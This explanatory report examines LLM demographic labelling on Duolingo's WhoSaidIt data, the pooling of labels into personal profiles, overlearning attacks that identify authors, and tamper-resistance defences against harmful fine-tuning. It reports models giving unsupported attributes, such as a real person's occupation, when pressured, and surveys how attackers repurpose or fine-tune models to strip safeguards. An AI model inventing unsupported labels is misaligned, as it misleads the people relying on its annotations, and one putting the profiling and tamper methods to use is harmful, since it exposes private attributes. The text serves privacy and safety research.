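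Duolingo had only one annotator per language, so it is unknown how well two annotators would agree under the new rules. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) gives a discouraging example from political science. Coders trained by the original researcher reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa. Independent coders who had only the published rules reached about 0.43, perhaps because the original team had settled hard cases in discussion without writing down every decision. Duolingo's team also discussed borderline cases. It added recurring ones to the rules, but outsiders might still apply the rules differently.

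### Four models and the revised labels

Gao and colleagues turned the rules into prompts for DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared the models' answers with the revised labels. The table gives the range of the models' macro-F1 scores. Macro-F1 averages the F1 score for texts that have the label and the F1 score for texts that don't. The table also shows how much the models agreed with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges.

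| Label | Kappa, old and new labels | Kappa among the models | Macro-F1 of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| male | 0.23 | 0.74 | 86.2–91.9% |
| female | 0.17 | 0.71 | 82.3–96.5% |
| child | 0.12 | 0.60 | 66.5–70.0% |
| adult | 0.36 | 0.79 | 81.6–86.8% |
| elderly | 0.80 | 0.73 | 81.2–94.5% |
| parent | 0.45 | 0.77 | 83.9–92.9% |
| meat-eater | 0.78 | 0.90 | 89.9–91.7% |
| vegetarian | 0.56 | 0.71 | 78.2–92.8% |
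| serious | 0.33 | 0.72 | 69.5–78.6% |

The detailed rules helped a lot with "parent". GPT-4.1's F1 for the texts with the label was 86.6% with the rules and 69.1% with just the short definition and one example. But three of the models did slightly better on "serious" without the rules.

Typical errors came from surface cues, such as choosing "parent" because the text mentioned somebody else's "mom", or "female" because it contained a feminine noun. Models also assumed relationships or intentions that the text didn't support. In the disagreements the researchers inspected, Claude and GPT-4.1 followed the rules' exclusions more often than Gemini and DeepSeek did.

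All four models did worst on "child", which was also the label the revision changed most. There are probably few sentences that only a child or teenager would say. "I have homework" could come from a pupil, a university student or a parent taking an evening class, so annotators have to decide how much weight to give the most likely speaker.

The models agreed most on "meat-eater", the label with the weakest evidence about the speaker. Almost any mention of meat, fish or eggs qualifies for the label, so a model can follow the rule fairly well just by recognising food words. A model's consistency on this label therefore doesn't show that the speakers eat meat.

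A model can lose F1 for being stricter about evidence than the rules are. GPT-4.1 sometimes did not apply the label "vegetarian" to "Is this pizza vegetarian?", treating the question as neutral about the speaker. This reading is reasonable, but it is an error under the rules.

Tai and Li propose comparing disputed texts with the written rules to find the source of each disagreement. The model may have broken a clear rule, the reference label may be wrong, the rule may be unclear or inconsistent, or the text may raise a question that the rules never settled. By this method, the "mom" mistakes are the model's. The pizza question arguably shows that Duolingo's rules are inconsistent, since the definition requires a sentence to state or imply that the speaker is vegetarian.

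Models score lower on the hard sample than they would on ordinary texts. On the public part of the dataset, which covers five languages and has a larger share of positive examples for most labels, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 97.6% on "parent" and 80.7% on "child". Gao and colleagues also scored models on the larger collection from which they had drawn the hard texts, keeping the old labels wherever nobody had revised them. F1 on "child" then rose above 70%. Part of that rise was guaranteed, because the team had picked out many of the texts on which Claude and the old annotators disagreed and relabelled them. Claude's scores need particular caution because its answers helped select the test texts.

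All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026. Since July 2025, Duolingo has used prompts based on the rules in its own work, and they cut a labelling job from about two weeks to three hours. A model can therefore now label a sentence before any person has read it.

### Whether models apply the definition they are given

A model that assigns the right label may have applied the written definition or relied on what the label's name usually means. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposed testing which by swapping the names and leaving the definitions unchanged. If the definition of "vegetarian" appeared under the name "parent", a model that followed the definitions would label "I'm a vegetarian" as "parent".

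Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran this test on three collections of political texts. On reports of protests, the small open model Mistral-7B followed the swapped definitions in 11% of cases and the familiar names in 56%. Training Mistral and a small Llama model on correctly labelled examples improved their ordinary scores, but in every comparison it also made them rely more on the familiar names. A model can therefore achieve a high F1 while making little use of the definitions.

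Detailed rules improve the labels of small models. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026), these rules raised the average macro-F1 of four open models on news events from 0.457 to 0.633. Yet 21% of the answers changed when the researchers listed the same rules in reverse order. GPT-4.1's gain on "parent" was similar, and it likewise doesn't establish that the model was applying each clause of the rule.

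Models' labelling errors are also hard to correct with further guidance. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine LLMs label toxic comments. Adding definitions, examples or both corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made without them. When given a definition from a different dataset, the models changed many answers but remained about as confident as before. A team therefore couldn't detect a bad rule from the model's confidence.

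Most of these models were small or already old when the studies appeared, and swapped names are a strange instruction that no annotator would receive. Someone could run a milder test on WhoSaidIt by renaming "serious" to "label 9", keeping the definition and checking whether the scores change. If the scores rose, the original name had probably made the definition harder to follow.

### When the text gives no evidence

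Recent commercial models are much better at following what a text states. They still have trouble with texts that state nothing relevant, which is the usual case for gender in Duolingo's sentences.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on short descriptions of ordinary people who shared a name with one of 995 public figures. Some descriptions contradicted the famous person's age, occupation and country, while others left these out. The researchers told the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer that they couldn't determine the attribute.

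When the text contradicted what a model had learned about a public figure with the same name, none of the three models gave the learned answer. When the text didn't give an occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini always declined to name one, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's occupation in 17% of cases, age in 15% and country in 7%. For example, given "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", it answered that the person worked in entertainment.

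Of GPT-5.6 Luna's 359 unsupported labels, 354 were true of the public figure, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have confirmed nearly all of them. The researchers had asked about the text, but the model described the real person instead.

All three models sometimes guessed gender from a first name, despite the instruction. Claude declined to guess 86% of the time, Gemini 93% and GPT-5.6 Luna 68%. Adding one sentence warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project reduced how often GPT-5.6 Luna declined to 50%. Promising a bonus for specific answers reduced it to 51% and raised the share of unsupported occupations to 29%. Duolingo's "meat-eater" prompt tells the model to answer 1 if unsure, which also discourages it from withholding a label, though Duolingo wants that effect.

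Replacing names with a placeholder removed all the unsupported occupations, ages and countries. On texts that indicated gender through pronouns, it also raised every model's accuracy on gender to 100%. A reminder that the person might only share a famous name worked equally well for occupation, age and country, but it made GPT-5.6 Luna less likely to record a gender that the text did indicate.

The answers a model can choose from also affect how closely it keeps to the evidence. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six decision models, which assign a probability to each option so that other software can act on the most likely one. Havinga wrote eight phrases that a child might write, none of which indicated gender, and asked the models whether the writer was a girl, a boy or non-binary. Two models answered "girl" more than 80% of the time. When Havinga added the option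 "can't tell", four models chose it every time, and the other two chose it 92% and 79% of the time.

One of these models, clef-flash, gave "girl" an average probability of only 0.59 relative to "boy". But 89% of its answers that named one of the two were "girl", because picking the likeliest option each time turns a small preference into a nearly uniform label. Eight phrases are too few to estimate the size of the effect in general.

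Models add gender in other tasks as well. *ProText* (2026) found that models misgendered people in fewer than 5% of cases when the original text used gendered pronouns, but often did so when it gave no explicit information about gender. One model added "her" and "lady" to a text about a social worker whose gender the original never mentioned. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) found a similar problem in speech. When speakers said things that went against a gender stereotype, a model inferred their gender from the content instead of the voice, and was wrong about most of them in all three languages tested.

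Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each attribute doesn't prevent stereotyping either. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 LLMs pairs of texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English. When asked whether the speaker was educated, the models answered yes 69 percentage points less often, on average, for the African American Vernacular English version. Changing only the name in a biographical text had much smaller effects, usually of a few points.

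Education isn't one of WhoSaidIt's labels, and Törnberg's models had no detailed rule about what counts as evidence of it. But requiring them to use only cues within the text wouldn't have prevented the error, because dialect is such a cue. The rule also has to specify which cues count. Duolingo's rule, for example, doesn't count having a wife as evidence that a speaker is a man.

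## What the labels reveal when one person's texts are pooled

A rule about which cues count as evidence applies to one text at a time. It doesn't prevent pooling, or combining the labels of many texts by the same person into one conclusion about them.

A 34-year-old vegetarian mother wrote the five forum sentences that went through Duolingo's rules earlier. Two of them received no label, but together the five received "female", "adult", "parent" and "meat-eater". The first three labels are correct, and all three came from one sentence, "As his mother, I signed the form". Anyone who attaches the pooled labels to her username has most of what she reported in the survey.

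### The chance of at least one hit

Suppose someone runs a "parent" label over everything a forum user has written, and flags the user if any sentence gets the label. Let *p* be the chance that a parent's sentence contains a real cue that the software catches, and *f* the chance that the software labels a sentence by mistake. A parent's sentence escapes the label only if neither happens, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). All *n* of the parent's sentences escape with that probability multiplied by itself *n* times, so

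*P*(at least one hit, parent) = 1 − [(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]^*n*

Non-parents produce only false alarms:

*P*(at least one hit, non-parent) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

The table uses invented values. One in a hundred of a parent's sentences contains a cue (*p* = 0.01), the software mislabels one in a thousand sentences (*f* = 0.001), and 40% of the forum's users are parents.

| Sentences per user | Hits required | Parents flagged | Non-parents flagged | Share of flagged users who are parents |
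|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 88% |
| 200 | 1 | 89% | 18% | 77% |
| 200 | 2 | 65% | 1.7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 1 | almost 100% | 63% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% | 0.4% | 99% |

The label identifies almost no parents from one sentence per person but nine in ten from 200, using the same software and the same rule for the label. The list of people identified as parents also becomes less accurate, because each extra sentence is another chance to flag a non-parent by mistake.

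Requiring a second hit solves most of that problem. Only half of the users with exactly one hit in 200 sentences are parents, so dropping them removes some parents from the list along with nearly all the non-parents. With 1,000 sentences per user, a threshold of five hits separates parents from non-parents almost perfectly.

Pooling also makes a lack of hits informative. A 0 on one sentence is no evidence that its speaker is childless, but in this example only 8% of users with no hits in 200 sentences are parents, compared with 40% of the whole forum.

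These results depend heavily on *f*. If the software mislabels 1% of non-parents' sentences, the one-hit rule flags 87% of non-parents, and only 43% of the people it flags are parents. Picking users at random would do nearly as well. The WhoSaidIt scores don't establish which value of *f* is realistic, because Duolingo's test samples contain far more positive examples than a forum would.

### Why real hits are not independent

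The formula treats each sentence as having the same chance of a hit, whatever the user wrote before. But people differ in how much they disclose. Some parents mention their children every day and others never do, so the hits are concentrated among some users.

*ReportAGE* (Klein, Magge and Gonzalez-Hernandez, 2022) searched 1.2 billion tweets by 245,927 people for statements that give the writer's exact age, such as "It's crazy, tomorrow I'll be 20", which makes the writer 19. The software found 411,083 such tweets, about one in 2,900, or 1.67 per person. If everyone had posted them independently and at the same rate, 81% of users would have had at least one and 50% at least two. The software extracted an age for 54% and found several statements for 34%. Part of the gap arises because some people tweet far more than others.

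False alarms can also cluster in certain people, and then a second hit adds little evidence. Suppose all the false alarms in the forum example come from one non-parent in twenty, such as teachers who call their pupils "my kids", and the software mislabels 2% of these people's sentences. The average false-alarm rate is still one in a thousand, but the one-hit rule now flags 4.9% of non-parents and the two-hit rule 4.6%. Requiring a second hit removes many parents from the list but few of these non-parents, so the share of parents on it falls slightly, from 92% to 90%.

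In conversations with a chatbot, one disclosure can cause the next. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) used an LLM to play 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from an American census survey, in 80 sessions with an assistant. When the assistant could consult its notes from earlier sessions, it mentioned something it had recorded about the user in 38% of its replies, often taking it for granted, and the simulated users tended to confirm it or let it pass. After the assistant's first reply in a session, users disclosed the exact value of an attribute in 18.5% of their messages, compared with 12.1% without the notes. When the researchers removed the assistant's mentions of an attribute, later disclosures fell by about twice as much as the effect on the next message alone would predict.

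If the user doesn't correct a wrong guess, it also goes back into the notes, and the model may predict it again later. Someone counting hits in those notes could mistake one error for several independent pieces of evidence.

### One statement can label a whole history

Tigunova, Yates and colleagues (2020), in *RedDust*, pooled self-disclosures on a large scale. They searched Reddit posts from 2006 to 2018 for patterns such as "I'm a" followed directly by a word like "mother" or "man", so that "I'm a far cry from a mother" wouldn't count. They also used the bracketed "[30f]" format and the gender tags that some forums let users display. They discarded posts from gaming forums and posts with quotations, where "I" may refer to someone else, and dropped users who gave conflicting values for gender, age or family status.

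This produced labels for about 353,000 users, including the age of 122,000, the gender of 55,000 and the family status of 12,000. The other labels were for professions and hobbies. Three people checked 50 labelled posts for each attribute. All 50 age labels were correct, along with 48 for gender and 43 for family status, where phrases like "partner in crime" had caused errors.

RedDust labels family status only as single or having a partner, so it has no label for parents. But its list of words that indicate gender includes "mother" and "father". Someone who wanted a list of parents could start from the same posts and keep the information about parenthood that Tigunova and colleagues didn't need.

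One statement about age can reveal how old a person was when they wrote each of their other texts. *Two is better than one*, a study of emotional language, used tweets such as "I'm 50 today, happy birthday to me!". The researchers worked out each writer's date of birth from one tweet, then calculated the writer's age at every other tweet they could download, up to 3,200 per person. Most of those tweets presumably gave no hint of the writer's age.

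Several statements of age by the same person also help expose errors, because age rises by one year every year. Klein and colleagues compared the ages their software had extracted from each person's tweets with the dates of those tweets. For 70% of the people with several statements, the ages matched the dates to within a year. For the rest, at least one extracted age was probably wrong. Parenthood can't be checked this way, but someone who writes "My son starts school today" can be labelled a parent in all later posts, though not in posts from ten years before.

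### What software finds in ordinary posts

Explicit statements rarely reveal more than one attribute of a user. In RedDust, only about 6% of users have labels for more than one. LLMs find far more in a long posting history because they also use indirect clues. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) collected an average of 857 posts each from 250 Reddit users. One LLM agent planned the work, another fetched posts in batches of ten, and a third extracted personal details, with the evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A fourth merged each batch with the existing profile and resolved duplicates and contradictions. The profiles contained an average of 86 attributes per user, counting only those with a confidence of at least 4.

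Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the inferences and accepted every one with a confidence of 4 or 5. Like Staab and colleagues, they didn't know who the users were, so the check can't detect an inference that is reasonable but false.

Unsupported guesses can also accumulate in a profile. In a pilot for *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), models received three facts about an invented person and updated their notes over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 ended with more than 120 inferred attributes. The pilot used only two invented people, and the prompt told the models to keep what they had written, which favours accumulation. But two smaller models given the same prompt dropped 70% to 82% of their attributes from one round to the next, so the growth depends partly on the model.

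In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which posts such inferences rest on. Their system reads each post separately and extracts entries such as "part-time work" or "college student", each with a link to its post, then connects related entries in a graph. To infer an attribute, the system retrieves the relevant part of the graph, and GPT-4o answers and cites the entries it used. The system can then follow the links from those entries back to the posts.

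On SynthPAI, the public dataset of invented people, GraphProfiler inferred 86.7% of attributes correctly. On 208 real Reddit users from PANDORA, who had written 93,591 comments in total, it got sex right for 88.5% and age for 80.8%. An age range counted as correct if it contained the true age. The single-prompt method of Staab and colleagues was more accurate, at 92.1% overall, but seven of the comment histories were too long for it.

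The more important result is how few posts the system cited. For a typical Reddit user, it cited 2.6% of the posts for age and 3.1% for sex. That would be 12 to 14 comments in a history of 450, the average in this test. Rules that leave 97% of someone's posts unlabelled may therefore still allow a profile of that person.

A model can cite posts that had little to do with its answer, so the researchers tested the citations. When an LLM saw only the cited posts, it inferred the attribute correctly in 51.9% of cases, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts by the same user. Two members of the research team also judged 100 sets of posts without knowing which were cited. They rated 85% of the cited sets and 33% of the random sets as at least partly supportive.

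The researchers then took 30 Reddit users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts and ran the whole process again. Success fell from 100% to 73.3%. But it also fell to 88.3% when they deleted the same number of random posts instead, a surprisingly large effect for so little text. Some of the loss probably comes from the model giving a different answer whenever it rebuilds the graph. The cited posts do matter, but we can attribute at most about 15 points of the drop to them specifically.

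The 73.3% is discouraging for users who want to hide an attribute. Even if they could identify and delete exactly the posts the system had relied on, it could still infer the attribute in most cases, because long histories contain other cues to it.

### How much would survive strict evidence rules

Before the Reddit test, Khan and colleagues removed comments in which users directly stated their age or sex. Much of what GraphProfiler found must therefore rest on evidence that a strict annotator would reject. For example, it inferred that an invented student in SynthPAI had a low income from three comments that mention counting money for essentials, "juggling job & college plates" and having "part-time gigs". None of them states an income. When the researchers removed these comments, GraphProfiler's answer changed from low to medium.

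An annotator with a rule like Duolingo's for gender would give none of these comments an income label, so pooling the labels from a thousand of them would reveal nothing about income. Strict rules therefore offer some protection, and an older experiment allows a rough estimate of how much. *Listening between the Lines* (Tigunova, Yates and colleagues, 2019) calculates how well a reader who caught every explicit mention, but used no other cues, would identify the gender of film characters with at least 20 lines each. The reader scores 1 if the right word appears anywhere in a character's lines and otherwise guesses, with an expected score of one half. The average score across characters was 0.67, so the right word appeared for only about a third of them. A model that also learned from indirect cues reached 0.77.

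Similarly, when Tigunova and colleagues deleted the posts used to label RedDust's users, a neural network still predicted gender from the remaining posts with 86% accuracy and family status with 82%.

The simulation by Kaneko and colleagues allows a comparison across more attributes. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the assistant and its notes available, the model could correctly infer 65% of the users' attributes from the accumulated record. A filter that rejected any message stating or confirming an attribute reduced this to 58%. A stricter filter, which also rejected messages that narrowed an attribute down, reduced it to 51%. Much of the 51% presumably comes from guessing common values, such as having health insurance. If we treat it as a floor, direct statements and hints each account for about half of what the conversations revealed. The proportions were similar for the other three models.

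People have trouble withholding hints about themselves. In a pilot, Kaneko and colleagues asked eight human participants not to state any of eight attributes during 30 sessions about matters in their own lives. The model still correctly inferred three to six of the attributes for each person. For seven participants, these included at least one that they didn't remember giving away.

However, Duolingo's rules accept implications as well as direct statements for some labels. "My grandchildren are playing" doesn't state an age, so it could pass a filter for statements of age, but it qualifies for the labels "elderly" and "adult". GraphProfiler's questions about age also cover signs of parenthood, which the "parent" label would record. Strict labels would therefore capture some of the evidence that remained in the Reddit test. Nobody has run WhoSaidIt's rules over the same histories, so the size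 of the overlap is unknown.

### Which attributes pooling exposes most

With strict labels, pooling probably exposes age and parenthood most. People mention both in passing, in words that leave little doubt, and one mention remains useful for years. Klein and colleagues recovered age for more than half of their users from explicit statements alone. There is no comparable figure for parenthood, but everyone in their collection was included because they had announced a pregnancy on Twitter, so a single announcement was enough to mark each person's whole account.

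Inferring gender depends more on the labelling rules than inferring parenthood does. Many people never state their gender, so a strict annotator would leave most of their sentences unlabelled, however many they wrote. If software can also use style and subject matter, gender is one of the easiest attributes to recover. A rule that excludes those cues therefore protects gender more than it protects parenthood.

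Loose labels can become useless when one person's texts are pooled. The rule for "meat-eater" accepts "My friend had pork", which a vegetarian might easily write. If one in fifty of each vegetarian's sentences were like this, 98% of vegetarians would get the label at least once in 200 sentences. A list of supposed meat-eaters made this way would include nearly everyone on the forum.

Pooling texts helps least with inferring personality, because few sentences state a trait and extra text mostly adds weak evidence. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) studied the chat histories of 668 ChatGPT users. According to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), the study analysed over 62,000 chats, more than 90 per person, and its model identified traits with at most 60%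 accuracy.

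## What a model trained on narrow labels still learns

Pooling uses only the labels a model outputs. But to produce a label, the model first turns the text into a list of numbers, called a representation, which usually contains more information than the label. Anyone who can see these numbers, or has a copy of the model, may be able to infer attributes that nobody labelled.

### Why a label doesn't limit the representation

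A neural network processes a text in layers. Each layer calculates new numbers from those of the previous layer, and a final step turns the last layer's numbers into a label. Training adjusts these calculations until the labels are mostly right. It doesn't penalise the network for computing numbers that also reveal something else.

Suppose a small network labels tweets by age, and its last layer produces two numbers. One rises with slang and the other with mentions of homework. If they add up to more than 0.8, the network labels the tweet "under 18". Anna uses a lot of slang, so her tweets typically produce 0.9 and 0.1. Ben complains about homework, so his produce 0.1 and 0.9. Both pairs add up to 1.0, so both writers get the same label, but anyone who sees the two numbers can tell Anna's tweets from Ben's, even though the training labels didn't include who wrote each tweet.

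Song and Shmatikov (2019) call this effect overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They found it in networks that classified faces, photographs of places, tweets and reviews.

### Identifying authors with an age classifier

For the Twitter test, Song and Shmatikov took data from PAN's 2016 contest and dropped very short tweets and users with fewer than 50 tweets. This left about 46,000 tweets by 151 users. They trained a network on 80% of the data to predict a user's age group from a single tweet, and tested it on the rest.

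They then simulated an attacker who wants to know who wrote a tweet. The attacker runs tweets by known authors through the age network, records the last layer's numbers for each one, and trains a second network to predict the author from those numbers. When the attacker intercepts the numbers for a new tweet, the second network predicts its most likely author, even though the attacker never sees the tweet. This can happen when an app processes text partly on the user's phone and sends only these numbers to a company's server, supposedly to protect privacy.

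The table shows the results for tweets and for a similar test on Yelp, where the network learned to predict the score a reviewer gave. "Guessing" means always choosing the most common answer.

| | Guessing | Ordinary training | Training that suppresses authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: age group | 45.2% | 76.2% | 58.0% |
| Twitter: author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% |
| Yelp: review score | 42.6% | 57.8% | 56.8% |
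| Yelp: author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% |

The attacker identified the author of 38.5% of tweets from a network that had ordinary training on age labels alone. The Twitter test may exaggerate the effect because each user has only one age. The network could partly solve its task by learning to recognise the 151 users, which would make authorship part of what it needed to learn. The Yelp test mostly avoids this problem, since the same person gives different scores in different reviews. The effect there was smaller, with the attacker doing about twice as well as guessing, but it is better evidence of overlearning.

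In both tests, the author is also one of about 150 known people, so neither test shows that an attacker could pick a stranger out of a whole platform.

The last column shows an attempt to remove the authorship signal during training. A third network tries to identify the author from the representation, and the main network earns a reward when it fails. For Twitter, training minimises

age loss − γ × author loss,

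where each loss measures how wrong the predictions are and γ sets how much weight the suppression gets. The result was a poor bargain. The age network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, while the attacker lost only about an eighth. Raising γ hurt age accuracy further without doing much more against the attacker.

The attacker could also undo some of the suppression. Song and Shmatikov trained a separate network on the attacker's own tweets, without suppression, and then learned a conversion from the suppressed numbers to the unsuppressed ones. This brought author identification back to nearly 37%.

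Suppression also requires training examples that are labelled with the attribute to be hidden and that vary in it, which limits its use with a dataset like WhoSaidIt. Song and Shmatikov trained networks to recognise gender using only faces of one race. An attacker could still infer race from the networks' representations of new faces with 61% to 62% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for guessing. That was almost the same as for a network trained on all the races. Duolingo's fictional sentences likewise contain no facts about real writers, so nobody could use them to suppress such facts. A model trained on the sentences might still be able to infer facts about real writers.

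### Repurposing a model with a small dataset

An attacker who has the whole model can read its representations and can also repurpose it for a task it wasn't built to do. Song and Shmatikov kept the early layers of their age network, replaced the later ones, and fine-tuned the model, meaning they continued training it, on a small set of tweets labelled with their authors.

The repurposed network identified authors 13 percentage points more accurately than a network trained from scratch when both used new data equal to 2% of the original dataset, or about 900 tweets (about six per user). With 10%, the advantage fell to 7 points, presumably because the network trained from scratch had enough examples to learn more on its own. The advantage on Yelp was smaller and less regular, between 0.3 and 8.5 points. On medical records, where the researchers repurposed a network that estimated mortality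 to infer age, repurposing made almost no difference.

Narrow training can give an attacker a head start, but how much of one depends on the data and the task. The head start appears to come from the early layers. These had learned very similar features in a network for recognising gender in faces and a network for recognising individuals.

Preventing repurposing therefore requires suppression in the early layers as well as the last one. On faces, suppressing identity in an early layer blocked repurposing but reduced accuracy on gender by up to 45 points at the strongest setting. Suppressing it in a late layer reduced accuracy only slightly, but the attacker could build on the layers before it. Song and Shmatikov conclude that regulators should focus on how people use models, because it may be impossible to list everything a model has learned.

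These networks were trained from scratch. Today, someone building a classifier for "parent" or "female" would normally start with a model already trained on large amounts of text, and an attacker could do the same. The narrow labels would then add little to what the attacker already gains from that general training.

### Training a model to resist a task

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, tried to take away that head start for one chosen task. Their approach, called task blocking, trains a model so that adapting it to a harmful task is no easier than starting with an untrained model, while it stays useful for other tasks. They measure the head start with *n* training examples as

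head start(*n*) = best score of the pretrained model − best score of an untrained model,

where "best" means after trying many ways of training on the same *n* examples. If a pretrained model reaches 75% with 50 examples and an untrained one reaches 60%, the head start is 15 points. Task blocking aims to reduce it to zero or below.

The researchers used short professional biographies. The model had to still be able to classify a person's profession but be hard to train to identify gender. The researchers replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their". With the original pronouns, even an untrained model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so prior training gave no advantage to remove.

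The training method has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop simulates an attack. It takes a copy of the model, adds a final step that predicts gender, and fine-tunes the copy on biographies labelled by gender for *K* steps. The outer loop then checks how well the copy predicts gender at each stage of the attack, and changes the original model so that the same attack would work less well next time. It also trains the original on professions, which stops it from simply forgetting everything. The quantity that the outer loop minimises is

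*L*(profession) − (1/*K*) × [*L*₁(gender) + … + *L*ₖ(gender)],

where *L* is the loss and *L*₁ to *L*ₖ are the copy's losses after each of the *K* steps. Meanwhile, the simulated attacker improves too, as the outer loop adjusts its final step and its learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model.

With only two genders in the data, a model that always gave the wrong answer would have a very high loss, but an attacker could reverse its answers to get the right ones. The method therefore corrects the copy's answers as well as it can before calculating the loss, so training doesn't reward the original for being reliably wrong.

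After 50,000 rounds of this training, the researchers attacked the model. They made 50 attempts for each amount of data, varying the learning rate and other settings, and repeated the search six times. The blocked model learned gender no better than an untrained one at every amount of data tested. Suppression without the inner loop, much like the method Song and Shmatikov had tested, had no visible effect once the attacker fine-tuned the model. Simulating 16 steps of an attack protected against real attacks of up to 1,000 steps. The blocked model still classified professions well, though it had practised that task throughout training.

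Henderson and colleagues call their experiment small-scale. They tested only one pair of tasks, on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. They didn't test whether blocking also increases the computation needed when data is plentiful, or study attacks that add small trainable modules to the model, which they left for later work. Using the method also requires knowing the harmful task in advance and having data for it.

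That last requirement is awkward for a model trained on WhoSaidIt. To stop it from inferring the gender of real writers, its makers would need real people's writing labelled by gender, the kind of author-level data that task-limited labels are meant to avoid. They would also be trying to block one gender task while teaching another, and those two tasks are harder to separate than professions and gender were. Recognising that "As his mother, I signed the form" has a female speaker is useful for both, so a model made hard to train for the attacker's task would probably do Duolingo's task worse.

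### Resistance to fine-tuning since 2023

Later researchers have applied similar ideas to much larger models. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (2025) describes SEAM, a method that links the training effects of harmful and harmless data so that fine-tuning on harmful examples also damages the model's general abilities. In the paper's tests, SEAM resisted weak attacks, and strong attacks left the model practically unusable.

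Independent tests of other defences have been much less encouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, including five with special defences. It tried nine kinds of attack with 40 settings each, and counted only attacks that kept at least 90% of the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complied with harmful requests, every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack.

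One of the defences, TAR, also trains the model against simulated attacks in a nested loop. It lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any attack the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Some defences worked against a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. With the best settings, Booster cut the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither of the two defences tuned this way kept the score below 0.82.

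*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands of harmful examples or more, while the best results confirmed by other teams are around several hundred training steps. Even a model that withstands thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) also concludes that current safeguards typically fail when someone modifies the model by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model or removing parts of it.

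All this work is about dangerous requests that a model should refuse, so it bears only indirectly on profiling. The results show that developers can't rely on training alone to keep a downloadable model from being adapted. But Staab and colleagues found that models seldom refuse requests to infer traits like gender or parenthood, so an attacker who wants to do this rarely has a refusal to remove.

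Developers could instead try to keep the relevant knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Casper and colleagues report that this can work for entire scientific fields, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Attribute inference would be particularly hard to prevent this way, because it draws on ordinary knowledge about schools, families, slang and places, which a model also needs to understand most of what people write.

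Removing information doesn't guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it, either. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled some of a model's internal numbers, which left its answers unchanged but altered how quickly fine-tuning worked. After the rescaling, a model trained on filtered data learned the missing subject about as fast as one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers also constructed a simple case in which a model contains no information about a task but still learns it in a single training step.

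### User attributes inside chat models

Researchers have also looked for overlearning in chat models. They use a probe, which is a simple classifier, to test whether a user's attributes can be predicted from the model's internal representations. Song and Shmatikov's attack works the same way, but researchers who probe chat models usually want to understand the model.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. They worried that a chatbot might adapt its answers to what it had inferred about the user without the user noticing. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports probes that identified demographic groups from users' introductions with 100% accuracy. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge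 in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) used 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users stated their gender, race and class, and reports that researchers could read all three from the models' internal numbers with high precision.

These scores are less impressive than they look. If a user writes "I'm a woman" and a probe then finds "female" in the model, the probe may only show that the model has kept track of the sentence. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score that a simple method gets from the text alone, and a ceiling, the best score that the full text allows. The useful result is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

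(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe with an accuracy of 0.96 closes only a fifth of the gap if the floor is 0.95 and the ceiling is 1.

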